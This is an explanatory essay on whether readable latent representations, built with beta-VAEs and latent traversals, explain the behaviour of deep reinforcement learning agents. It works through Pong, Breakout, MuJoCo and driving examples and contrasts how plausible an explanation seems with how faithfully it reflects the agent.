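# Do interpretable latent representations explain the behaviour of deep reinforcement learning agents?

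## Latent representations in a reinforcement learning agent and how they are made visible

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error. The network acts as an agent that receives observations from an environment, picks an action, and gets back a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Before picking an action, the network compresses its observations into a much shorter list of numbers, called its latent representation. Each number is one latent. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what the latents stand for. Some researchers try to make the latents readable, usually by turning them back into pictures, and hope that people will then understand why the agent acts as it does.

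### The agent and its game

Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, is a convenient running example because it has little in it besides a ball, two paddles and a score. Farama Foundation's *Pong* documentation describes the version that researchers use, in which the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. The agent wins a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball passes its own. Each observation is a colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels, or 100,800 numbers. The agent has six actions. It can do nothing, press the fire button, turn right, turn left, or turn in either direction with the button pressed. Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* explains that right and left refer to turns of the wheel on the old paddle controller, which move the paddle up and down on the screen.

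The agent's policy, written π, is the function that turns an observation into a probability for each action. For one frame, it might assign a probability of 0.80 to turning left and 0.04 to each of the other five actions.

Most frames of Pong bring a reward of zero, so training has to aim at a sum over time. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the return from time t as

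R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point that comes 50 steps from now counts for about 0.6 of a point. The value function V(s) is the return that the agent can expect, on average, from state s onwards if it keeps to its policy. Reward measures immediate performance and value measures performance in the long run, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts the difference. A ball already on its way past the left paddle has a reward of zero in the current frame and a high value.

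### From frame to latents to action

Mnih and colleagues typically use one convolutional network (a network whose early layers slide small filters across the image) with two outputs. The first is the policy, a softmax that converts a raw score for each action into probabilities that sum to one. The second is the estimated value, a single number. The two outputs share every earlier layer. *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016) gives the sizes of these layers for Atari games: a layer of 16 filters, a layer of 32 filters, then a fully connected layer of 256 units.

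Those 256 numbers are the latent representation, and the layers that produce them form the encoder. The policy output receives only these numbers, so if two frames produce the same 256 numbers, the agent gives them the same action probabilities, however different they look to a person. Some agents also have a memory. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a scheme in which each new observation updates an internal state z, and the policy acts on z. An agent playing Pong needs a memory or several frames at once, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving.

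Training adjusts the 256 units only to improve the policy and value outputs. A unit that mixes the ball's height with part of the left paddle's position is as good as any other if the agent scores points. Training therefore does not favour units that a person could name. Researchers who want such units have to add a second training objective, usually one taken from a different kind of network.

### The variational autoencoder and the weight β

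*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE. An encoder compresses an image x into latents z, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from them, without using actions or rewards. For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise.

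Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added one adjustable weight, β. Training maximises, on average over the images,

L = E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

and β = 1 gives back the plain VAE.

The first part, the reconstruction term, is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image given the sampled latents. It rises as the reconstructed image gets closer to the original, pixel by pixel. A pixel of the ball counts as much as a pixel of the background.

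The second part is the KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over latents for this image, and p(z) is a fixed reference, the prior: a standard normal distribution for each latent, all independent of each other. For a single latent the divergence works out as

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

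A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has a KL term of zero and gives the decoder only noise. Suppose instead that a latent encodes the ball's height, and for some frame has μ = 2 and σ = 0.1. Its KL term is then about 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.4 bits). *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) points out that the KL term, averaged over the data, is an upper limit on how much information the latents can pass to the decoder. The KL term therefore penalises information, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Encoding the ball's height in that frame improves the training objective if it raises the log-probability of the image by more than 3.8 at β = 1, or by more than 15 at β = 4.

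Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that a heavier penalty for departing from the prior would make the latents more readable by disentangling them, so that each latent responds to a single factor of the scene and hardly at all to the others. They gave two reasons. The prior treats the latents as independent, so a stronger pull towards it should push the encoder towards independent latents. A tight limit on information, combined with the need for good reconstructions, should also favour the most efficient code, and when a scene is built from independent factors, that code stores each factor separately.

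But independence is not enough, as the same paper acknowledges. Older statistical methods such as principal component analysis also produce independent coordinates, and these generally don't match anything a person would call a factor. Burgess and colleagues tried to explain what makes latents line up with factors. When the encoder is penalised heavily for the information it passes on, its noisy distributions for different images overlap, and the decoder sometimes receives a draw that fits a neighbouring image better. This harms reconstruction least if images with neighbouring codes look alike, so the code becomes smooth, meaning that small changes in a latent produce small changes in the picture. Factors also differ in how much they contribute to reconstruction, so the best code stores some more precisely than others. The encoder can set its noise only for each latent separately, not along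 a direction that mixes two of them, so it has to put two factors in different latents to give them different precision.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, and six years later *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) still called the rationale for the weight "not entirely clear", while accepting that disentangling happens in practice. Pong also fits the assumptions badly. Higgins and colleagues expect disentangling when at least some factors in the data vary independently. In frames from a skilled agent, the right paddle follows the ball, so their heights rise and fall together and a single latent is an efficient way to store both.

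*A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that the training objective can only fall or stay level as the weight β rises, and concludes that reconstructions get worse as the latents become more independent. When the limit on information is tight, the latents first lose the factor with the smallest effect on the likelihood of the pixels, according to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023). In Pong, that factor is probably the ball, which covers only a handful of the 33,600 pixels but is the one object no player can do without.

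No one has a formula for the right β. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) calls the best balance practically intractable to find. Higgins and colleagues recommend choosing β with a score that needs some labelled data or, where no labels exist, by visual inspection. A researcher who chooses β by visual inspection has selected the model for being readable, so its readability is to be expected.

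### A latent traversal, step by step

A latent traversal is the usual way to find out what a latent encodes. Suppose a β-VAE trained on Pong frames has five latents (an invented number).

1. Pick a seed frame, say one with the ball near the top, and run the encoder on it. Taking the means and leaving out the noise gives z = (1.4, 0.6, −0.9, 0.2, 0.0).
2. Choose one latent, say the first. Replace 1.4 by −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and leave the other four numbers alone. This gives seven vectors, from (−3, 0.6, −0.9, 0.2, 0.0) to (3, 0.6, −0.9, 0.2, 0.0).
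3. Run the decoder on each vector and lay the seven pictures side by side.
4. Look along the row for what changes, and give it a name.
5. Return to the original vector and repeat with the next latent.

Burgess and colleagues use the same range, −3 to 3, which covers nearly all of a standard normal distribution. The result for the invented model might look like this.

| Latent | Value in the seed frame | What changes along the row | Name a person might give it |
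|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | The ball climbs from bottom to top | Ball height |
| 2 | 0.6 | The ball moves from left to right | Ball's horizontal position |
| 3 | −0.9 | The right paddle slides upwards | Agent's paddle |
| 4 | 0.2 | The left paddle slides upwards and the ball drifts with it | None that fits: two factors in one latent |
| 5 | 0.0 | Nothing | Unused |

A person names the latents by looking at the pictures, without using the policy. An agent relies on a latent if changing that latent alone changes what the agent does. Testing this requires feeding the same seven vectors to a policy and recording the action probabilities. If the probability of turning left rises from 0.05 to 0.90 as the first latent increases, the agent relies on that latent. If all six action probabilities stay the same across the seven vectors, the agent does not rely on it for this seed frame. The pictures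 look equally clear in both cases. The test is possible only if the policy takes these latents as its input, and in many published systems it does not.

### Three places for a readable latent

In *Towards Governing Agent's Efficacy*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained an agent whose policy takes readable latents as input. One encoder serves both the policy and a decoder that predicts the next frame. Training maximises L_policy + α·L_VAE, with α kept small to avoid disturbing the policy. They claim that this shared encoder allows human-level interpretation of the agent's behaviour. In *Interpretable Option Discovery using Deep Q-Learning and Variational Autoencoders*, Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2022) built a similar agent that passes the same random sample z to the decoder and to the part of the network that estimates each action's expected return.

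This arrangement allows the cleanest test because a change to one latent feeds into both the picture and the action. The picture alone is still weak evidence of what drives the action, since the decoder can depend heavily on a latent to which the policy gives almost no weight. Yang and colleagues' policy receives the standard deviations as well as the means, but a traversal changes only the means. The policy could therefore depend on numbers that hardly show up in the pictures.

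Other researchers train a separate autoencoder on frames recorded while the agent plays, without changing the agent. In *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) did this with a β-VAE and recordings of Atari agents that another group had trained. The agents never received the β-VAE's latents, so they could not have relied on them. Pictures from such a model show which scenes the agent encounters and how they follow one another, but they would look the same if the agent ignored half of what is in them.

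An experimenter can also involve the agent by decoding an altered latent into a frame and giving that frame to the agent as an observation. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) designed their method around this in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They observe that a typical VAE produces blurry images that lose the details on which an Atari agent's decision often depends, such as the ball in Pong. If the decoder leaves out the ball, the agent is responding to the decoder's error. They therefore gave more weight to errors in the regions to which the agent's policy is most sensitive, and penalised any difference between the agent's output on the original frame and on the reconstructed one. Even with these changes, the experimenter alters only the scene, and the agent encodes that scene in its own latents, which nobody has examined.

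The remaining option is to attach a decoder to the activations of an agent that has finished training. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) cuts a trained policy network at its second-to-last fully connected layer, calls the vector there z, and uses a generative model to produce game images. (Agents with a world model, a network that predicts the next latent state, often come with their own decoder.) With this approach, the agent acts on the same latents that the decoder turns into a picture. A good picture shows that information about the scene is decodable, meaning that a separately trained network can recover it from the latents, but the policy may not use that information. The decoder may also draw a plausible left paddle when the activations contain no information about it, because every frame in its training data had one. Since no KL term shaped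 these latents, there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to have a meaning, and changing one can lead to what the paper calls "holes", regions of the latent space that decode into unrealistic images.

Wherever the latents are in the agent, a decoder produces the pictures, while the policy chooses the actions. A row of decoded frames in which the ball climbs is therefore evidence about the decoder. Do such frames also explain what the agent does?

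## What a human-level explanation of an agent's behaviour must do

Whether interpretable latent representations explain an agent's behaviour depends on what an explanation has to achieve. Yang and colleagues claimed a human-level interpretation of their agent's behaviour, and "human-level" can mean at least three different things.

### Three meanings of "human-level"

"Human-level" can mean that the explanation uses terms people use, for example "the ball is near the top" rather than "unit 137 has the value 0.62". A latent traversal can supply such terms.

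"Human-level" can also refer to a level of abstraction. People explain a tennis player's run to the net by what she was trying to do, and rarely by her muscles. *Intentional Systems* (1971), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, examines systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. His definition leaves open whether such systems really have beliefs and desires. "The agent moved up to return the ball" is an explanation at this level.

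"Human-level" can also mean "as good as the explanation a person would give". That is an odd standard for accuracy, since a player who explains her own backhand may be wrong about it. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research in philosophy and psychology on everyday explanation. He remarks that folk psychology, the everyday vocabulary of beliefs, desires and intentions, describes how people think they think.

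Decoded pictures can show that an explanation uses familiar terms, but explaining behaviour also requires reasons and goals. Anyone who watches the game can give such an explanation without opening the network, and on Dennett's approach it is acceptable as long as it predicts what the agent does next. Researchers who decode latents also name what inside the agent produced the action, so their explanation has to be true of the network as well, though it doesn't have to be as good as a person's.

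### Explaining a policy, a sequence or an action

"Behaviour" is vague too. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreed way to classify them. Its own scheme sorts methods by what they explain and how. A method can explain the agent's whole policy, one sequence of play, or one action in a given situation. In Pong, these would be how the agent plays, how it won a certain rally, and why it moved up in frame 212. The survey puts analyses of the latent spaces of deep Q-networks, which estimate the expected return of each action, among the methods for explaining a policy. A map of what an agent encodes may help explain how it plays without explaining why it moved up in frame 212.

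Earlier surveys divide the field differently. Saulières reports that Puiutta and Veith separate explanations of one choice from explanations of the whole policy, and models that people can interpret directly from explanations added after training. A simplified version of a scheme by Dazeley and colleagues separates perception methods, which explain how the agent's perception affects its actions and their outcomes, from action methods, which explain the choice of action and its effect on the outcome. A latent traversal on its own fits neither category, because it does not show the effect on the action.

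### Four requirements and a test case

An explanation of the kind that the latent-representation literature promises has to meet four requirements:

- People can read its terms.
- The agent relies on what the terms name.
- It shows why the agent took this action and not another, including when the consequences come many steps later.
- People who receive it can predict the agent, or find its faults, better than people who don't.

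A hypothetical agent plays Pong using a few latents, including one for the height of the ball and one for the height of the left paddle. The computer moves the left paddle to follow the ball, so the two heights nearly always agree. In training, the agent happened to learn to follow the left paddle and ignore the ball. A researcher runs a traversal of the ball latent, sees the ball rise across the resulting images, and wrongly concludes that the agent moves up because the ball is high.

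### Readable terms

The researcher's sentence is easy to read, since everyone who has seen Pong knows what a high ball is. It is less clear whether "ball height" is the right kind of term. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) proposes conditions for the concepts used to explain sequential decisions. A concept must come from human knowledge of the task, so "capturing a queen" qualifies but "higher Q-value" (a higher estimate of an action's expected return) does not. It must apply to many situations, which excludes a list of every piece on the chessboard. It must also relate to the goal, so the paper accepts "king safety" but rejects "Knight in A4", which by itself has no connection to winning.

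As a concept, ball height seems much like the knight's position. "The ball is about to get past the paddle" would be a better concept, but it combines the ball's height, direction and speed with the paddle's position. A traversal that changes one latent at a time will not show it unless the encoder happens to represent it in a separate latent.

An exact description of how an agent chooses its actions doesn't help people who can't understand it. For example, a policy output layer that turns 256 units into scores for six actions has 1,536 weights, and a complete printout of them would be accurate but almost useless. Miller calls this causal attribution, and argues that extracting a causal chain and showing it to a person is not necessarily an explanation, because for most AI models a lay user can't be expected to interpret the chain.

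### Reliance, and explanations that only sound right

The researcher's sentence is also false. If an experimenter changes only the ball-height latent, the invented agent acts as it did before, but it moves if she changes the left-paddle latent.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The paper is about language processing, but the distinction doesn't depend on language. It argues that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. If ten viewers of the Pong traversal all agreed with the researcher, that would be evidence only of plausibility.

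In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any explanation added afterwards. This applies to agents such as Yang and colleagues', whose policy takes readable latents as input by design. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is attention, a mechanism in language models that many researchers took to show which words mattered to the output, until others cast doubt on its faithfulness.

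What would a proper test look like? *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes it a condition that a check must be able to refute the explanation, and cites the finding of Adebayo and colleagues (2018) that an explanation method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights. Latent traversals fare badly here. Record the frames, scramble the weights of the policy, and the row of pictures comes out exactly as before. This holds even with a shared encoder, as long as the experimenter scrambles only the layers that belong to the policy alone. (How to measure reliance formally is a separate and harder problem.)

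### From what the agent sees to why it acts

Even if the agent does rely on ball height, the explanation is still incomplete. According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, whose theory Miller presents, people explain intentional behaviour mainly by reasons, which are the beliefs and desires in light of which someone acted. Malle distinguishes reasons from their causal history, the background that produced them. Knobe and Malle give the example of Jessie, who punishes her son. Her reason is that he broke a window. The fact that she is a tyrant is part of the causal history of that reason, since she would never have thought "I am a tyrant; therefore I should punish my son".

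De Graaf and Malle argued in 2017 that people will expect machines to explain themselves in the same way. Thellman and de Graaf repeat the proposal in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, and add that an explanation has to identify the specific desire that led to the action, not just one that could have. "It wants to win" fails because it fits everything a Pong agent does, including its mistakes.

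A latent that encodes the scene can supply at most the belief part of a reason for acting. Suppose two agents share the same frozen encoder, but one is trained to win points and the other to lose them. When the ball is high, the first moves up to meet it and the second keeps out of its way. Both agents have the same latents and the same latent traversals, so something other than the encoded scene must explain why they behave differently.

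This gap is much wider in reinforcement learning than in classification. In Miller's running example, a program labels a picture "spider" and not "beetle" because the animal has eight legs, which are visible in the picture. A frame of Pong doesn't show which action is correct. Training made the agent more likely to move up in similar frames because points tended to follow many frames later. An explanation therefore has to mention consequences that aren't visible in the frame, the reward that makes them matter, and what the agent learned to expect, which may be wrong. If the agent plays steep shots because its value estimates for them were too high during training, the explanation has to include that error.

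It is doubtful that the reward itself is one of the agent's reasons. Reward changed the weights during training, but the trained policy doesn't receive it as an input when it picks an action. In this respect, reward is more like Jessie's tyranny than the broken window. To ascribe a goal to the agent, a researcher needs evidence from its behaviour. Miller describes a test, which goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, based on the idea that someone who intends to reach an end will try another way when the first is blocked. Romeo climbs a wall that separates him from Juliet, whereas iron filings blocked on their way to a magnet just stop. The invented Pong agent behaves like the filings. When the left paddle is frozen, the agent keeps its own paddle still while the ball goes past. The explanation "It moved up to return the ball" described the agent's ordinary play well enough, but implied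 a goal that the agent did not have in any robust sense.

Decoded frames nearly always contain a good reason for what the agent did, so a reader can easily assume that the agent acted for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone in fact acts. A ball about to get past the paddle is a normative reason to move, whether or not it is why the agent moved. Someone who finds the ball in the frame and stops there has only justified the action, and in Miller's terms a justification shows why a decision is good but need not describe how the system reached it.

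### This action and not another

Miller considers it one of his most important findings that explanations are contrastive. People who ask "Why P?" nearly always mean "Why P rather than Q?". Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls P the fact and Q the foil. Whether an answer is good can depend on the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving it closed. It is a bad answer if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because her being hot would explain either action.

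Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, don't accept that all questions have a foil. They think that people also ask about plain facts, often out of curiosity, and that the answer then has to follow the causal chain without gaps. Here is their classification of questions, applied to Pong.

| Kind of question | Example from Pong | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why did the paddle move up? | The causal chain from frame to action |
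| Contrast between properties | Why did it move up and not stay still? | What separates the two actions in the same state |
| Contrast between objects | Why did this agent move up when another stayed still? | A difference between the agents or their situations |
| Contrast over time | Why did it move up in frame 30 and down in frame 40? | A change in the scene or in the agent's memory |

Latents can help explain why an agent's action changed from one frame to another, since the change may be due to a difference in their values. They can't explain why the agent moved up instead of staying still in the same frame, because every latent has the same value for both options. That explanation has to come from the policy and from what each action leads to.

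Two actions can differ in expected return because of an event many steps later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can return the ball either by staying still or by moving up. Staying still sends the ball back flat and leads to an even rally, with an expected return of about 0. Moving up makes the ball hit the edge of the paddle and go back steeply, which wins the point 60 steps later with probability 0.7 and otherwise leads to the same even rally. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected return of moving up is 0.7 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.38, and the whole difference between the actions comes from the chance of winning that point. The network that Mnih and colleagues typically use estimates a value for the state but not for each action, so a researcher would have to obtain this difference by running the game on from both choices many times.

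Das and colleagues admit that their concepts do not cover actions whose purpose lies several steps ahead, such as a pawn move made only to capture a rook two moves later. For robots and video games, where a single step is too short to mean anything, they let a concept describe a series of actions. But naming the series does not explain why its first step was worth taking.

The word "counterfactual" causes some confusion. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) criticises researchers for often conflating contrastive and counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome, as in "If the ball had been lower, the agent would have stayed still." A contrastive explanation clarifies the difference between two outcomes. In *People Attribute Purpose to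 Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe another kind of counterfactual, which changes the action and follows its consequences. "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" explains the purpose of stopping, whereas "if the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" explains only what triggered it. Counterfactual images of the agent's surroundings also explain only the trigger.

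Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to explain what a vehicle did in 14 driving scenes, and 382 others to rate the explanations. The raters scored explanations by purpose significantly higher than counterfactual ones, which fits Malle's theory. But the counterfactual prompt asked only for changes to the scene that would make the vehicle act differently, so the result doesn't show that people dislike counterfactuals about consequences. The quality ratings also measure only how plausible people found the explanations.

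When an agent samples its actions, the latents may explain the probability of each action, but they cannot explain why a particular one was sampled. For example, an agent that gives its most likely action a probability of 0.80 will, by chance, take a different action in about one frame out of five.

### Prediction and faults

An explanation should also let people do something they couldn't do without it, such as predict the agent's actions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test by Doshi-Velez and Kim, called forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation, but not the model, and try to work out the model's decision. For the Pong agent, viewers would see a few frames and the researcher's sentence and then choose among the six actions. They would probably do well, but so would viewers who saw only the frames, since anyone can guess that a competent player will move towards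 the ball. The test therefore needs to compare the two groups, and the comparison is most informative in situations where the agent does something a sensible player wouldn't. For example, with the left paddle frozen, the researcher's sentence would make viewers' predictions worse.

Helping users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the model when they see highlighted punctuation, so they perform better, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its output.

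The explanations that Das and colleagues generate raise a related worry. Experts labelled states of the game with concepts, and a separate network learned to match the concepts to what the agent does, so that a lunar lander's action comes with a sentence such as "Fire left engine because it decreases tilt". Users who received such explanations performed better at the task. But the network would retrieve the same sentence for any agent that went through the same states, whatever made it fire the engine. The concepts also determined extra rewards during training, which gives some reason to expect the agent's behaviour to reflect them, but we would still need to test whether the agent relies on them.

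### What a partial picture is good for

There is a good case that a readable picture can be useful without meeting all four requirements. No everyday explanation is complete. Miller notes that people rarely expect the whole cause of an event, and that most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops without tracing the causes back very far. Jacovi and Goldberg think that strict faithfulness is out of reach, because any explanation simplifies the model and so must deviate from it somewhere. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, which may vary between tasks and between regions of the input. For example, a latent might explain the Pong agent's moves well when the ball is close and badly when it is far away, and an engineer who knows at what distance the explanation becomes unreliable can still use it.

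Pictures can also rule out explanations, even though they leave out goals, consequences and foils. This is easier than confirming an explanation. If the encoder gives the same latents to frames with the ball high and frames with the ball low, then "it moved up because the ball was high" is wrong, and the engineer knows that the encoder needs repair. A decoder that fails to draw the ball is weaker evidence, because the fault may lie with the decoder. A picture that neither confirms nor rules out an explanation can still suggest what to try next. An engineer who notices that the left paddle is much sharper than the ball in every decoded frame might think to freeze the paddle, and would then find the invented agent's fault within minutes.

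The argument works best for people who can run that experiment. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the program reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no way to find out that it is unfaithful. A supervisor who has to approve an agent's actions from decoded images alone is in much the same position. She needs evidence that the agent relies on what the images show before she can treat them as a reason to approve.

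## Evidence from latent traversals

Yang and colleagues make an unusually strong claim for latent traversals. They write that their decoder's images explain the agent's "inner intentions in selecting actions for a desired next state". Their aim is oversight, and they argue that people who govern AI agents must first understand how those agents perceive the world. Because their policy takes the readable latents as input, the claim is more likely to be true here than in systems where the policy never receives them.

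### How the action gets into the latents

Their method, the action-conditional β-VAE, is a β-VAE whose decoder predicts the next frame and receives the agent's action as well as the latents. With n latents, the encoder's output is 2n numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each. The action vector has m entries, where m is smaller than n. One step of training goes like this:

1. The policy chooses an action from the 2n numbers, and a random draw based on the same numbers gives the latents z.
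2. The training program pads the action vector with zeros to length n and adds it to z. This changes the first m latents and leaves the others as they were.
3. The decoder turns the sum into a prediction of the next frame.
4. The training program compares the prediction with the frame that the environment actually produced.

The VAE's part of the training objective is

L_VAE = E[log p(s_{t+1} | z_t + a_t)] − β · KL(q(z_t | s_t) ‖ N(0, I))

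where s_t is the current frame, a_t is the padded action and N(0, I) is the standard normal prior. For the Atari game Breakout, β was 10, and α, the small weight of this quantity in the total objective, was 0.001.

The addition in step 2 largely determines what a traversal will look like, because the decoder receives only the sum. If the first latent is 0.3 and moving right adds 1 to it, the decoder receives 1.3, just as it would if the latent had been 1.3 and the agent had done nothing. So once the decoder has learned what moving right does, a traversal of the first latent has to show the paddle going right. The researchers chose in advance what the first m latents would encode, whereas with an ordinary β-VAE they would have to look at the pictures to find out.

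### What the experiments found

The only experiment that scores how readable the latents are uses random actions, so it has no policy to explain. Yang and colleagues turned dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, into an environment whose frames contain a heart and a square. The actions move, resize or rotate the heart, while the square changes at random at every step. The latents are scored from 0 to 1 on disentanglement and on completeness, which is high when a single latent holds all the information about a factor.

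| Model | β | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE without the action | 20 | 0.133 | 0.231 |
| Action added to the latents | 1 | 0.233 | 0.288 |
| Action added to the latents | 20 | 0.390 | 0.405 |

Adding the action and using a heavier penalty both help, but 0.390 is still far from 1. The comparison is also unfair to the β-VAE in the first row, which had to predict where the heart would go without knowing the action. The random actions matter more than the scores for the question of explanation, because the method produced readable latents even though an agent that acts at random has no reasons for what it does.

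In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Yang and colleagues used five latents. According to the paper, the first four, which receive the action, encode things like the movement of the paddle, and the fifth encodes everything else, such as the bricks and the scoreboard. The captions do not mention the ball, which the player has to track to stay in the game. With only one latent for everything the agent doesn't control, the model can't give the ball, the bricks and the score a latent each, so it disentangles only what the agent controls from what it doesn't.

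The models for two other Atari games, Seaquest and Space Invaders, used 20 latents each. The action vector has 18 entries in Seaquest, which leaves two latents for everything outside the agent's control, and six in Space Invaders, which leaves 14. A single action moves the player's vessel so little that the figures show it enlarged.

Four simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo receive lists of numbers as observations instead of images. Yang and colleagues changed one latent at a time, measured how much each entry of the next state varied, and found larger effects for the latents that receive the action. They say the results are harder to interpret visually than in the other environments, probably because a torque at one joint affects the whole body.

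### From the pictures to the policy

Yang and colleagues' argument that these pictures explain behaviour has roughly five premises and a conclusion:

1. The policy and the decoder both work from the output of the same encoder.
2. Adding the action separates what the agent controls from the rest of the scene.
3. People can tell what each latent encodes by looking at the decoded frames.
4. Changing a latent is almost the same as changing its mean, because σ mainly scales the noise.
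5. Changing the mean makes the policy choose the action whose effect the decoder draws.
6. The pictures therefore explain the agent's choice of action.

The shared encoder is part of the design. The experiments partly support the claims about separation and readability, and the step from latent to mean is reasonable for the decoder. Premise 5 is the problem, because the paper asserts it but reports no test on the Atari games that feeds the altered means to the policy and records the resulting action.

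There is also good reason to expect premise 5 to fail. Adding "move right" to the first latent has to shift the paddle to the right in the predicted frame, so that latent could naturally encode the paddle's horizontal position. Suppose it does, and suppose the ball is coming down in the middle of the screen. When a researcher raises the mean of the first latent, the decoder draws the paddle further to the right, and the policy receives numbers that place the paddle to the right of the ball. A good policy would then move left, even though the decoded picture shows the paddle moving right.

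It would have taken little work to run the policy on the altered means and count how often the most probable action has the effect shown in the decoded image.

Even perfect agreement would not show why the policy chose the action, because the policy turns its 2n numbers directly into an action without generating or comparing the predicted frames. Deleting the decoder after training would not change how the agent plays. A row of frames in which the paddle slides right therefore shows only what moving right would do. "Desired next state" doesn't describe any step in how this agent picks an action.

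This decoder is still somewhat useful because it can show the counterfactual effect of an action, such as where the paddle would be if the agent had moved left. Most decoders in this literature only redraw the current scene. But this decoder's prediction covers a single frame, in which the paddle moves a few pixels, and the agent usually moves to meet a ball that arrives much later.

### Overriding the latents of a running robot

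In MuJoCo, Yang and colleagues fed altered means of the action latents to the policy during an episode and watched how the robot moved. They set all the means to zero except one, which they varied between −5 and 5. In Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, each of these latents produced a recognisable movement, such as spreading or gathering the legs. By controlling the first two means, they made the runner do a back-flip without a new reward. Christiano and colleagues had earlier taught another simulated robot to back-flip using a reward based on human preferences.

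This is evidence of reliance, since the experimenters changed only the means, and the physics engine rather than the decoder determined what happened next. The strength of the evidence is hard to judge, because the paper shows the movements as sequences of pictures and doesn't report how often the flip succeeded or how many settings the authors tried. It also has no comparison with an ordinary policy network. Large changes to almost any layer close to the output will move a robot's legs, and some of those movements will look like something a person can name.

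The size of the changes is also a problem. Fewer than one in a million draws from a standard normal distribution fall outside the range from −5 to 5. The encoder's outputs need not follow that distribution closely when α is small, but setting most of the action latents to zero and another to 5 probably gives the policy an input it never receives in normal operation. The flip shows that an operator can control the robot this way. To explain the ordinary gait, the experimenters would have to make small changes, within the range that occurs in normal operation, and compare the resulting steps with the usual ones.

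In the abstract of the version they published in 2019, Yang and colleagues still claim that the method can lead to "ex post facto governance" of agents.

### Traversals in driving systems

Kargar and Kyrki (2021), in *Increasing the Efficiency of Policy Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, asked the more modest question of whether the latents had captured the traffic scene. They trained a VAE on bird's-eye views from a driving simulator, with three decoders that produce images of the scene, the car's planned path and the future motion of other vehicles. They then froze the encoder and trained a deep Q-network to drive, using the means of the 20 latents and a separate hazard signal that measures conflict between the car's route and the predicted paths of other vehicles.

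The researchers varied one latent at a time, from one standard deviation below its average to one above, and decoded the results into images. The images changed in road layout, traffic-light colour, route and the positions of other vehicles, and the researchers concluded that the latent space is meaningful. They state that they were not trying to solve disentanglement. They did not pass the altered latents to the driving policy, and no traversal of the 20 latents could show the influence of the hazard signal, which reaches the policy separately.

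The colour of the traffic light is visible in the decoded pictures, but the agent still runs many red lights. At a five-way intersection with 100 cars in the town, the full system passed red lights at a rate of 21 per cent, against 38 per cent for a system whose VAE had learned only to reconstruct the scene. The encoder may lose the colour in crowded scenes, or the policy may give it little weight. Running the light may also bring more reward. The penalty was 10, and the speed reward, as the paper describes it, was the car's speed in metres per second, so one step at 10 metres per second would offset the penalty. A traversal can't distinguish between these explanations. A test of reliance on the traffic-light latent could settle whether the policy responds to it, but the explanation by reward doesn't involve the latents.

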